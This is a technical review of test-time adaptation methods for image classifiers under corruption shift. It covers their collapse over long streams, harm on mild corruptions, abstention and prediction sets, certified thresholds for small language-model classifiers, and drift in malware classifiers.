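CCC draws its photographs from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000, so each one appears about 150 times in a run, with a new random crop and usually a different mixture of corruptions. It is therefore a better test of long exposure to changing corruptions than of long exposure to new scenes.

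### A baseline that resets on a schedule

Press and colleagues compared existing methods with a deliberately simple one, RDumb, which restores the source model after every 1,000 updates. Between resets it uses ETA, which is EATA without the penalty for moving important weights away from their source values. ETA ignores predictions that have high entropy or resemble the average of earlier predictions, and it gives more weight to the more confident of the rest.

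Unlike the version of TENT that resets before each corruption, RDumb does not need to know when the corruption changes. These are the mean accuracies with a ResNet-50:

| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
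| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

The ranking changes on longer streams. CoTTA is 2.5 points better than recomputing normalization statistics alone on the shorter sequence, but 20 points worse on CCC-Medium. ETA is second only to RDumb on the shorter sequence, but its accuracy falls to about 1% on CCC-Medium. Among earlier methods that keep adjusting their weights, only EATA beats the source model at all three levels with a ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

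Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On the four extra corruption types, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined slowly. Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using these extra types, not the test corruptions. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so the choice between 1,000 and 2,000 matters little.

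The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CoTTA. Press and colleagues describe it as restoring 0.1% of its weights at each update, whereas the CoTTA paper reports 1%. The higher rate would keep the network closer to the source model and might delay or prevent the collapse. Press and colleagues did test other settings for EATA, but RDumb was better at every entropy threshold they tried, and a stronger penalty did not stabilize EATA on the vision transformer.

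RDumb's lead over EATA is also uneven. On CCC-Easy it is 1.1 points, with a spread of 0.6 to 0.9 points between runs. On CCC-Hard, EATA was ahead on four of the nine networks tested. On one of those, a Swin transformer, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, against 9.3% for the source model. Regular resets limit how long damage can build up, but they don't guarantee that adaptation helps between resets.

The standard CIFAR-10-C sequence is too short to measure the benefit of these resets. It ends after 750 updates, so RDumb with its usual interval would never reset and would behave exactly like ETA.

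Collapse is also hard to notice in use. Press and colleagues found that the network's weights keep growing under entropy minimization, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning. Scheduled resets work without a warning. Some newer methods instead update the network only when they detect a substantial shift, which saves computation but makes them dependent on the detector.

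Maharana and colleagues say that evaluations often underexplore long-term stability. They report that TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the 15 corruptions, while CoTTA and PETAL stay stable. CoTTA's collapse on CCC suggests that even ten rounds are too few to establish stability, although the two tests also use different images and networks. RMT's 13.9% comes from a single round, so it does not show whether RMT would continue to outperform its source model over the 117,000 updates of a CCC run.

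## Where an average over CIFAR-10-C hides harm: a 2026 study of 75 conditions

The standard sequence uses only the harshest severity, where an unadapted network makes many errors for adaptation to correct. On milder corruptions, adaptation can make a network worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha looked for such cases by measuring accuracy separately in all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C.

The source model was a WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench, a public collection of trained networks. The study compared it with three adapted versions: one with only new normalization statistics, called BN-adapt in the study; one adapted with TENT; and one adapted with the study's own partial version of EATA, which filters the images that TENT would learn from.

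In each condition, every method classified the same 10,000 images in batches of 200, starting from a fresh copy of the source model, so nothing carried over between conditions. These are the accuracies, averaged over the 15 corruption types:

| Severity | Source model | BN-adapt | TENT | EATA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
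| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Mean gain over source, in points | | 12.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 |

At severity 5, the source model has an error rate of 43.5%, BN-adapt 20.4% and TENT 18.6%. The 2022 CoTTA paper reports the same three figures in a test that resets TENT before each corruption. This match suggests that Guha Majumdar and Saha set up BN-adapt and TENT correctly, but it does not show whether they set up EATA correctly.

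The mean gain depends on the choice of corruptions. TENT gained 28.0 points on noise, 15.4 on blur, 8.4 on digital corruptions and 5.1 on weather. Noise makes up a fifth of the conditions but contributes 42% of the mean gain. Without noise, the mean gain would be 9.6 points.

### Harm rate and worst-case accuracy

The harm rate is the share of conditions in which an adapted model is less accurate than its source model. It was 8.0% for TENT (6 of 75 conditions) and 9.3% each for BN-adapt and EATA (7 of 75). All three methods reduced accuracy on brightness at severities 1 to 3, and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. BN-adapt and EATA also reduced accuracy on fog at severity 2.

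The source model was already at least 90% accurate in these conditions. *Tent Example* reports that RobustBench's default WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, so there are few errors to correct when the images are only slightly brighter.

At severity 1, the harm rate is 4 in 15 (27%) for every method. At severities 4 and 5 it is zero, so the standard sequence could not have shown any of this harm.

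The losses were small. On brightness at severity 1, accuracy fell by 0.79 points with BN-adapt, 0.89 with EATA and 1.14 with TENT. BN-adapt only recalculates the statistics, yet it lost more than two-thirds as much as TENT, so recalculation is a likelier cause of most of the harm than TENT's extra update. The source model's statistics come from a large training set and probably already suit these images, while a batch of 200 gives a noisier estimate. Guha Majumdar and Saha instead suggest that recalculation does almost nothing when images are nearly clean, and that TENT's extra update does the damage.

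A harm rate counts a loss of 0.01 points the same as a loss of 10, so it should be reported with the size of the losses. Suppose some of a camera's images are like those at severity 5, where TENT gains 24.9 points on average, and the rest are only slightly too bright, where it loses 1.14. TENT would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 4% of the images were severely corrupted, so leaving the network unadapted would be better for a camera that almost never produces such images.

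The harm rate also does not capture damage within a condition. If adaptation corrects 500 wrong predictions but makes 400 correct ones wrong, accuracy on 10,000 images rises by one point and the condition counts as a success, despite the harm to anyone who relied on those 400 predictions. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not record confidence or entropy for individual images, which limits what they can say about why predictions changed.

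Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy a method reaches in any condition. It can reveal a condition in which a system is almost useless despite a good mean. The source model's lowest accuracy was 27.1%, on impulse noise at severity 5, where BN-adapt reached 63.7%, EATA 64.0% and TENT 67.0%. Worst-case accuracy does not show the harm adaptation caused, because that harm occurred on easy images, while adaptation helped greatly on severe impulse noise.

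An adapted model's worst condition may also differ from its source model's. Guha Majumdar and Saha report accuracy under impulse noise for every method but don't show that impulse noise was each method's worst condition. The figures for the adapted models are therefore upper limits on their worst-case accuracy.

### Overlapping intervals and paired differences

Guha Majumdar and Saha estimated the uncertainty of each mean gain by resampling the 75 conditions. The 95% intervals were 9.4 to 15.1 points for BN-adapt, 10.3 to 16.3 for TENT and 9.4 to 15.2 for EATA. These intervals overlap, so Guha Majumdar and Saha say the ranking of the three methods is not established.

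The overlap does not show whether the methods differ. The intervals are wide because the gain over the source model varies between conditions, from about −1 point on slightly bright images to almost 40 on severe impulse noise. All three methods share this variation. Suppose method A gains 0, 10 and 30 points in three conditions and method B gains 1, 11 and 31. Their separate intervals would overlap almost completely, although B is better by one point in every condition.

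A paired comparison subtracts one method's accuracy from the other's in each condition and tests whether the mean difference could be zero. Guha Majumdar and Saha used a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, only to compare each method with the source model. They could have used the same test to compare TENT with EATA.

Their published figures still limit what it could have found. TENT was 1.04 points more accurate than EATA on average, and the mean absolute difference was 1.08. They would be equal if TENT had won in every condition. Since they are so close, TENT's losses to EATA must total less than 2 points over all 75 conditions, while its wins total about 80.

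The largest difference was 3.0 points, on severe impulse noise. The mean squared difference is at most the largest difference times the mean absolute difference, or 3.0 × 1.08 = 3.24. The standard deviation is therefore below 1.5 points and the standard error of the mean below 0.18, so a 95% interval for TENT's lead would be no wider than about 0.7 to 1.4 points.

That calculation treats the 75 conditions as independent, but some are nearly the same test, such as fog at severity 4 and fog at severity 5. A more cautious analysis would first average the five severities, leaving one difference per corruption type. With 15 differences, the same reasoning gives an interval no wider than about 0.2 to 1.9 points, which still excludes zero. All the conditions reuse the same 10,000 photographs, so a full analysis would resample photographs too, keeping every corrupted version of a photograph together.

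TENT therefore probably beat this version of EATA on this network, but that doesn't establish whether it would beat EATA with the recommended settings.

### Why EATA hardly adapted

The mean absolute difference in accuracy between EATA and BN-adapt was only 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that filtering out unreliable images can leave EATA with so little to learn from that it behaves like BN-adapt, but the settings they used suggest a different cause.

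Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, designed EATA with two filters and a penalty:

- **Entropy filter.** An image with entropy E contributes to the update only if E is below a limit E₀. Its weight is then exp(E₀ − E), so confident predictions count more. The limit is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 0.92 for CIFAR-10.
- **Redundancy filter.** EATA keeps a running average of earlier softmax outputs. It skips an image if the cosine similarity between its output and this average is above a limit ε.
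- **Penalty on change.** The training loss includes β Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ⁰ its source value and ωᵢ an estimate of its importance on ordinary images. A larger β holds the network closer to the source model.

Niu and colleagues set ε to 0.4 and β to 1 for CIFAR-10, and ε to 0.05 and β to 2,000 for ImageNet. Guha Majumdar and Saha applied the ImageNet values to CIFAR-10-C. They may have taken them from Niu and colleagues' published code, which covers only ImageNet.

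The right limit for the redundancy filter depends on the number of classes. If the running average is spread evenly over C classes, its cosine similarity with a softmax output p is 1/(√C × |p|), where |p| is the length of p as a vector. This length is at most 1, when the network is completely confident, so the similarity is at least 1/√C.

| Dataset | Classes | Lowest possible similarity | Recommended limit |
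|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.05 |

With ten classes and a limit of 0.05, even the most distinctive image is too similar to the running average to pass the filter, unless a class makes up less than about 1.6% of that average. The filter doesn't apply to the first batch, because no average exists yet. EATA could therefore make one ordinary update in each condition and then almost none in the remaining 49 batches, while the heavy penalty pulled the network back towards its source values.

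This would explain why EATA matched BN-adapt so closely. The cause is probably the redundancy filter rather than the entropy filter, because the entropy limit was the recommended one. The number of images that passed each filter would settle this, but Guha Majumdar and Saha do not report it.

With the recommended settings, EATA uses most images for its updates. Niu and colleagues tested it on the same 75 conditions with a smaller network, a ResNet-26. EATA updated on 8,153 of every 10,000 images and had a mean error of 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for TENT and 28.4% without adaptation.

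*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) gives results for a WideResNet-28 at severity 5. The source model and BN-adapt had the same errors as in the 2026 study, 43.5% and 20.4%. TENT's error was 20.0%, and EATA's was 17.9%, compared with 20.3% for EATA in the 2026 study. The 2023 test didn't reset the networks between corruptions, so the comparison isn't exact, but EATA was clearly doing more than recalculating statistics. The 2026 ranking of TENT above EATA is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between them.

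### Larger batches

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size, using six corruption types at severities 3 and 5:

| Batch size | BN-adapt | TENT | EATA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 82.3% | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| 128 | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.4% |
| 512 | 83.6% | 84.8% | 83.8% |

BN-adapt and EATA improved with every increase in batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. TENT did so in only five. In the other seven, its accuracy peaked at a batch size of 128 and then fell slightly.

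Larger batches improve the normalization statistics but give TENT fewer updates, 20 for 10,000 images with batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha offer this as a possible explanation and say that testing it would require varying the number of updates independently of batch size. They also used a single learning rate in the main study, though a higher one might suit larger batches.

This test included none of the conditions in which adaptation did harm. If noisy statistics cause most of that harm, larger batches should reduce it. A run at severity 1 with batches of 512 would test this and take little compute.

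### A stream of 256 batches

Guha Majumdar and Saha looked for collapse by joining six corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 256 batches and never resetting the network. Each corruption lasted 32 batches at a time. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between.

No method showed a lasting decline in accuracy. TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second, and on motion blur from 86.5% to 86.7%. BN-adapt scored the same both times, 72.46% on Gaussian noise and 85.94% on motion blur.

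This is a mild test. The paper doesn't give the stream's batch size, but every accuracy it reports for the repeated corruptions matches a whole number of correct images out of 2,048, which suggests batches of 64. The stream would then contain about 16,400 images, roughly a ninth as many as the standard sequence, which is also short.

BN-adapt carries nothing over between batches, so its identical scores also suggest that the same images were used the second time. TENT had already adapted to those images once, so part of its two-point gain may not extend to new images.

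Longer tests have been less reassuring. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* reports that when TENT was run on 15 differently ordered sequences of all the corruptions in CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, its predictions drifted steadily towards a few classes. The measure of drift was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted share of each class.

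For example, if ten classes are equally common but the network assigns 30% of images to one of them and spreads the rest evenly, the distance is 0.2, and at least 20% of its predictions must be wrong. An operator who knows the true class shares can calculate the distance without labelling any images, and could therefore use it to detect a collapse that entropy would not show.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls the standard CIFAR test relatively simple. It sorts the corruptions into easy, medium and hard groups by the source model's accuracy and repeats each group in a cycle. But its CIFAR-10-C groups leave out brightness, the corruption that produced the most harm in the 75-condition study.

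The study also did not test what happens when conditions improve after severe corruption. In the 75-condition grid, TENT started each mild corruption from a fresh source model, and the stream contained only severity 5. Niu and colleagues tested clean ImageNet images after each corruption in a sequence without resets. TENT's accuracy on these images fell rapidly after the first three corruptions, eventually to zero, while EATA's stayed close to the source model's. The losses of about one point in a few grid conditions may therefore understate the harm TENT can do in continual use.

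### What abstention could change

All these results are for a network that always answers. If it can abstain, the more accurate method may no longer be the safer one. The study includes no failure AUROC values, so those below are assumptions, chosen to show how large a difference in ranking would matter.

Take the severity-5 images as one pool. BN-adapt is right on 79.56% of them. If its failure AUROC were 0.80, the formula that Traub and colleagues derived from accuracy and failure AUROC would give an AUGRC of

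0.20 × 0.7956 × 0.2044 + ½ × 0.2044² = 0.0534

TENT is right on 81.42%. With the same failure AUROC, its AUGRC would be 0.0475, which is better. But if its failure AUROC were below 0.761, its AUGRC would be worse than BN-adapt's, even though TENT is 1.9 points more accurate. The break-even value depends on what one assumes about BN-adapt:

| Assumed failure AUROC of BN-adapt | AUGRC of BN-adapt | Failure AUROC that TENT needs to match it |
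|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 0.0697 | 0.654 |
| 0.80 | 0.0534 | 0.761 |
| 0.90 | 0.0372 | 0.869 |

A fall of three to five points in failure AUROC would therefore cancel TENT's advantage. Differences of that size are realistic, since Zhu and colleagues moved failure AUROC on CIFAR-10-C by four to five points by changing only the training method.

The same reversal can happen at a single threshold. Out of 10,000 images at severity 5, BN-adapt makes 2,044 errors and TENT makes 1,858. If the confidence threshold flagged 60% of BN-adapt's errors and 50% of TENT's, BN-adapt would have 818 silent failures and TENT would have 929. At least 56% of TENT's errors would have to be flagged for it to do as well as BN-adapt.

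*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that TENT's calibration error tripled while it adapted to Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C, because the network became more overconfident. A confidence threshold chosen before adaptation would probably accept more of the network's errors afterward. But calibration error does not measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors, so this result does not show that TENT's failure AUROC falls, let alone by four points.

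Abstention would not make the source model competitive with BN-adapt at severity 5. The source model is wrong on 43.5% of images, so even a perfect ranking would give it an AUGRC of 0.095, much worse than the 0.0534 assumed for BN-adapt. On slightly bright images the source model is more accurate, so an adapted model would need a better ranking to match its AUGRC.

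## Measuring abstention and continual adaptation together

A confidence threshold chosen on clean images is even less reliable if the network then adapts, because the network's confidence scores change as well as its inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes a fixed classifier as well as a fixed distribution, so it stops applying after the first update, even if the images stay clean.

A threshold can fail in this way without any change in accuracy. If adaptation doubles the difference between a two-class network's raw outputs for every image, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.69, and 0.8 becomes 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would have declined the image at 0.8 before adaptation but accepts it afterwards. The images keep the same confidence ranking, so failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same, but any errors whose confidence rises above the threshold become silent failures.

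### Confidence after entropy minimization

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) describe TENT as optimizing the model for confidence. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022), which introduced AdaContrast, argues that optimizing for confidence disrupts calibration.

Later measurements support the objection. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports calibration errors on ImageNet-C of 5.3% for the source model, 12.6% for TENT and 8.7% for its own method. Calibration error tended to rise as accuracy improved over the source model, so reporting accuracy alone would hide the worse calibration. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) finds that TENT's overconfidence grows during adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C. Some newer work reports calibration error alongside accuracy, as *Hidden Trajectories Don't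 Lie* (2026) does for three benchmarks at severity 5.

Calibration is also unstable when the network doesn't adapt. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed network through 15 corruption types, and its calibration error fluctuated substantially. The error was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the relation between confidence and accuracy was very different in the two groups. A single correction for the whole stream would therefore not fit both.

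Their remedy is a confidence score that needs no labels. The method adds noise to the mean and spread of the signals in the network's first layer, which changes an image's style more than its content. The score is the share of these altered versions for which the network keeps its original prediction, lowered when the network seems to have collapsed. On average, it reduced calibration error by 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods.

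There seems to be little published evidence on failure AUROC after entropy minimization, so it is unclear whether TENT gets better or worse at ranking its ordinary errors. The nearest measurements concern images from unknown classes. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tests TENT on corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with house numbers. TENT classified 85.3% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly but rejected none of the house numbers. UniEnt, a version with a filter for unknown classes, classified only 68.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly but rejected 77.0% of the house numbers.

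If the two kinds of image are equally common and each abstention is worth c, TENT scores 0.43 and UniEnt scores at least 0.34 + 0.39c, so UniEnt is better whenever c is above about 0.22. These results don't show how well either method detects that it has misclassified a frog as a deer.

### Prediction sets for a network that keeps adapting

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. A common version works like this:

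1. Score each labelled calibration image as one minus the softmax output of its true class.
2. Choose a threshold τ so that about 90% of these scores fall below it.
3. For a new image, include every class whose softmax output is greater than 1 − τ.

With τ = 0.7, for example, an image with outputs of 0.55 for "frog" and 0.35 for "deer" gets a set of two classes. An image whose highest output is 0.25 gets an empty set. A system can answer when the set contains exactly one class and abstain otherwise.

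If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, about 90% of the sets contain the true class. Researchers call this percentage coverage, but "set coverage" is clearer because "coverage" can also mean the share of inputs that a system answers. Set coverage doesn't limit selective risk. Suppose 60 of 100 images get a single class, which is wrong for 10 of them, and the other 40 get larger sets that all include the true class. Set coverage is 90%, but a system that answers only when the set has a single class has a selective risk of 10/60, or 16.7%.

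*Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction sets to networks that adapt during the test. Shift creates a coverage gap, where fewer sets contain the true class than the user asked for. In one comparison with a 90% target, only 37% of the ordinary method's sets contained the true class. The paper doesn't name the dataset, but the network's 35% error rate suggests CIFAR-100-C.

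This gap is less dangerous than it looks because an empty set leads to an abstention, and at least 48% of the sets were empty, given that they contained 0.52 classes on average. At most 15% of the sets (0.52 − 0.37) can have contained only wrong classes. A system that answered only when the set contained a single class would therefore have failed silently on at most 15% of inputs, compared with 35% for the network that always answers.

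Lyu and colleagues try to close the gap by adjusting τ for each batch. They run the batch and the calibration images through both the source model and the current model, join the two models' outputs, and measure how much the joined outputs differ between the batch and the calibration images. The adjustment is this difference, ρ, multiplied by a fixed factor β. Lyu and colleagues intend to widen the sets, which requires a higher τ, but the printed formula subtracts βρ from τ, which would shrink them if β is positive.

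In the same comparison, the correction raised set coverage from 37% to 86%, but the average set grew to 9.3 classes, so a person would usually still have to choose among them.

The sets are smaller on CIFAR-10-C, which has only ten classes. These are some of the results at severity 5 with a 90% target and calibration images that the source model had not trained on:

| Adaptation method | Error rate | Set coverage | Average set size | Error rate with weighted updates |
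|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TENT | 21.7% | 87.9% | 2.33 | 19.3% |
| RDumb | 18.3% | 85.6% | 1.15 | 16.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.3% | 87.9% | 1.66 | 15.7% |
| RMT | 14.7% | 87.4% | 1.45 | 14.4% |

On CIFAR-10-C, set coverage was below the target for every method and setting tested, at between 84% and 89%. The small calibration set may be partly responsible. With only 50 images, set coverage would typically vary by about 4 percentage points from one calibration set to another, even without any shift.

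The results don't separate empty, single-class and larger sets, so readers can't calculate how often the system would answer or its selective risk. The share of sets that lack the true class is still an upper limit on silent failures, because it includes every wrong single-class set. For CoTTA this limit is 12.1% of inputs, compared with an error rate of 16.3% when it always answers.

The last column shows results when the sets are also used to weight the network's updates. Lyu and colleagues give an image full weight if its set has one class, less weight if the set is larger, and none if the set is empty. This helped TENT most, cutting its error on CIFAR-100-C from 62.2% to 46.0%. However, the method needs labelled source images during the test, which the CoTTA protocol does not allow.

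### Certified thresholds for language-model decisions

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures selective risk directly. It studies language models that choose from a numbered list of options, as a program might when sending a customer's message to the right department. The models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, were first trained on four tasks, including sorting news articles by topic.

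The system uses a small statistical model to estimate the risk of error from several signals besides the highest probability, including entropy, the margin between the two best options, and the number of options. For the 0.6B model, it also checks whether the answer changes when the options appear in a different order.

The certification procedure tests candidate thresholds on labelled calibration data, from strictest to loosest. A candidate passes if a 90% upper confidence bound on its selective risk is below the target. For a 10% target, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration examples can pass with five errors but not with six. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

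They then applied the thresholds to nine shifted environments, including banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets, exam questions, and familiar questions with reworded options. Three training runs gave 27 tests per model. These are the results for a 10% target, with coverage and risk averaged over the environments:

| Rule | 0.6B: coverage | 0.6B: risk | 0.6B: target broken | 4B: coverage | 4B: risk | 4B: target broken |
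|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest probability, certified | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The conformal sets answered the most inputs but had the highest risk, as one would expect from a method that controls set coverage.

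On the 0.6B model, the highest probability and the learned uncertainty score ranked errors almost equally well, with AURCs of 0.229 and 0.228, but the highest probability broke the target three times as often. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single probability threshold doesn't suit both a question with four options and one with 77, while the learned score takes the number of options into account. AURC can't show this difference because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

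The average risks are low partly because the paper counts the risk as zero in environments where the system answered nothing. In a separate test of one training run, a version of the system with the 0.6B model declined every banking request and financial tweet. If those two environments also contributed zeros to the 5.2% average, the average over the other seven was about 6.7%. The problem is worse at a 5% target, where the full system with the 0.6B model never answered and so never exceeded the target. Saeed and colleagues call this result vacuous.

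Five of the full system's six violations on the 4B model came from one training run. An analysis after the main experiment always applied the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and the other on two additional tasks. This reduced the violations to three for the 0.6B model and two for the 4B model, but according to the paper, the rule needs testing on new shifts.

SHIFT-JEV also switches to a stricter threshold when a detector raises an alarm. Detectors based on confidence or on the content of the inputs missed almost every change in class proportions, because each input still resembled earlier ones. A test that compared how often each label had recently been predicted with its usual frequency caught 95% to 99% of these changes. On the exam questions, the switch reduced the share of simulated streams that broke the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the 0.6B model, but only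 from 100% to 84% for the 4B model, which was often confident when wrong.

### When SHIFT-JEV accepts an update

Unlike TENT, SHIFT-JEV adapts with labelled examples. It trains a candidate model on new examples mixed with stored old ones, then compares the candidate with the current model on 80 held-out examples. It keeps the update only if two conditions hold:

- A one-sided sign test, which uses only the examples where exactly one model is right, gives p < 0.10.
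- Accuracy on earlier data falls by no more than 5 points.

If only the candidate is right on 12 examples and only the current model is right on 5, p is 0.07 and the update passes the first condition. If those counts are 10 and 6, p is 0.23 and SHIFT-JEV rejects the update, although the candidate is 5 percentage points more accurate on the 80 examples.

The models went through four stages: banking requests, a control with no shift, financial tweets, and general requests that often matched none of the options. SHIFT-JEV rejected the control update in every run. With the 0.6B model, it accepted the other three updates and reached an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from the training recipe, since removing the acceptance rule lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, while removing the stored examples lowered it by 4.8. With the 4B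 model, SHIFT-JEV rejected the update for financial tweets in every run and finished at 79.9%, compared with 80.3% to 81.2% for the competing methods.

After adaptation, Saeed and colleagues certified a new threshold for each kind of data, using 160 examples. They report the results for one training run. The last column is coverage multiplied by selective risk.

| Model | Data | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Silent failures |
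|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B | Original tasks | 76.5% | 64.5% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 0.6B | Banking requests | 56.0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 0.6B | Financial tweets | 60.2% | 1.2% | 40.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.6B | General requests | 89.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 4B | Original tasks | 89.3% | 85.7% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 4B | Banking requests | 68.0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 4B | Financial tweets | 69.7% | 7.3% | 27.3% | 2.0% |
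| 4B | General requests | 96.3% | 67.0% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Adaptation raised the 0.6B model's accuracy on banking requests from about 18% to 56%, but users would have received no additional answers. On general requests, the new threshold made both adapted models useful, whereas with the threshold from the original tasks they would have declined every request.

The worst selective risks come from very few answers. The 40% figure for the 0.6B model is two errors in five answers. The model's 11.6% risk on its original tasks comes from about 258 answers, so the true risk could still be below 10%.

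### Malware classifiers over several years

Android apps change over time because attackers and legitimate developers keep writing new software, whereas corruption benchmarks apply shifts that researchers designed. *AURORA* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) evaluates malware classifiers on three datasets of dated apps, the longest covering 2012 to 2018. Each classifier trains on the first year. Every month after that, it classifies the new apps, receives correct labels for 50 to 400 of those it scores as most uncertain or unusual, and trains again.

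They measure accuracy with F1, which balances missed malware against false alarms, and add these measures of reliability:

- AURC, to test how well confidence ranks errors.
- Coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of monthly F1 divided by its mean.
- Rejection-rate deviation, the average difference between the actual and intended number of rejections, as a percentage of the intended number.
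- Maximum drawdown, the largest fall in F1 that abstention causes in any month.

To measure the last two, Herzog and colleagues set each month's threshold from the confidence scores of earlier months. If a team plans for 400 rejections a month and gets 300, 500 and 1,200, the average difference is 333, so the deviation is 83% of the planned number. These swings matter because people have to examine the rejected apps, and the paper cites an estimate that an average organization can label about 80 a day.

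The ranking of methods depends heavily on the measure. These results are for Androzoo, the hardest dataset, with 50 labels a month. AURC is scaled so that the worst result for this dataset is 100, and F1 with abstention is an average over targets of 100 to 1,500 rejections a month.

| Method | F1 | AURC | F1 with abstention | Rejection-rate deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HCC | 75% | 23 | 70% | 57% |
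| DeepDrebin, smaller training set | 69% | 27 | 80% | 60% |
| Linear classifier, smaller training set | 69% | 18 | 45% | 45% |
| CADE | 66% | 60 | 78% | 46% |
| Linear classifier, full training set | 63% | 26 | 57% | 43% |

A different method is best in each column. HCC and CADE learn to place similar apps close together, while DeepDrebin is an ordinary neural network. CADE has a higher F1 than the linear classifier with the full training set, but its AURC is more than twice as high. The best method varies less between columns on the other two datasets, where DeepDrebin with the full training set has the highest or joint-highest F1 and the lowest AURC.

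The linear classifier with the smaller training set has the best AURC, but abstention lowers its F1 from 69% to 45%. AURC treats all errors alike, while F1 depends on which class they fall in. Herzog and colleagues make this point about DeepDrebin, whose F1 with abstention is better than one would expect from its risk-coverage curve. A security team would learn more from the number of malicious apps accepted as harmless than from either score.

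A stable rejection rate is not always desirable, because a system should reject more apps in months when it makes more errors. Herzog and colleagues accept this but argue that all the methods face the same drift, so differences between them reflect their confidence scores. This argument is incomplete because the classifiers also make different numbers of errors each month. The linear classifier with the full training set had the steadiest rejection rate on Androzoo, yet in one month its rejections lowered F1 by about 40%.

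### What to record over a stream

An evaluation of an adapting system that can abstain should report accuracy, coverage, silent failures and violations of the risk target for each stage of the stream. Here is an invented example with a 10% limit on selective risk and four stages of equal length:

| Stage | Accuracy | Coverage | Silent failures | Selective risk | Target met? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
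| Clean images | 95% | 90% | 1.8% | 2% | Yes |
| Fog | 80% | 70% | 5.6% | 8% | Yes |
| Noise | 60% | 75% | 18.0% | 24% | No |
| Clean images again | 90% | 40% | 0.8% | 2% | Yes |
| Whole stream | 81% | 69% | 6.6% | 9.5% | Yes |

The system meets the target over the whole stream, although almost a quarter of its answers are wrong during the noise stage. In the last stage, selective risk is back to 2%, but the system answers fewer than half as many clean images as it did at the start.

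Each stage must contain enough answers to measure risk reliably. If the true selective risk is 10% and a batch contains 100 answers, the measured risk will often be as low as 7% or as high as 13%, so a measured risk above 10% in a single batch is weak evidence of a violation. With 5,000 answers, which is half of one CIFAR-10-C condition, the typical error is about 0.4 percentage points.

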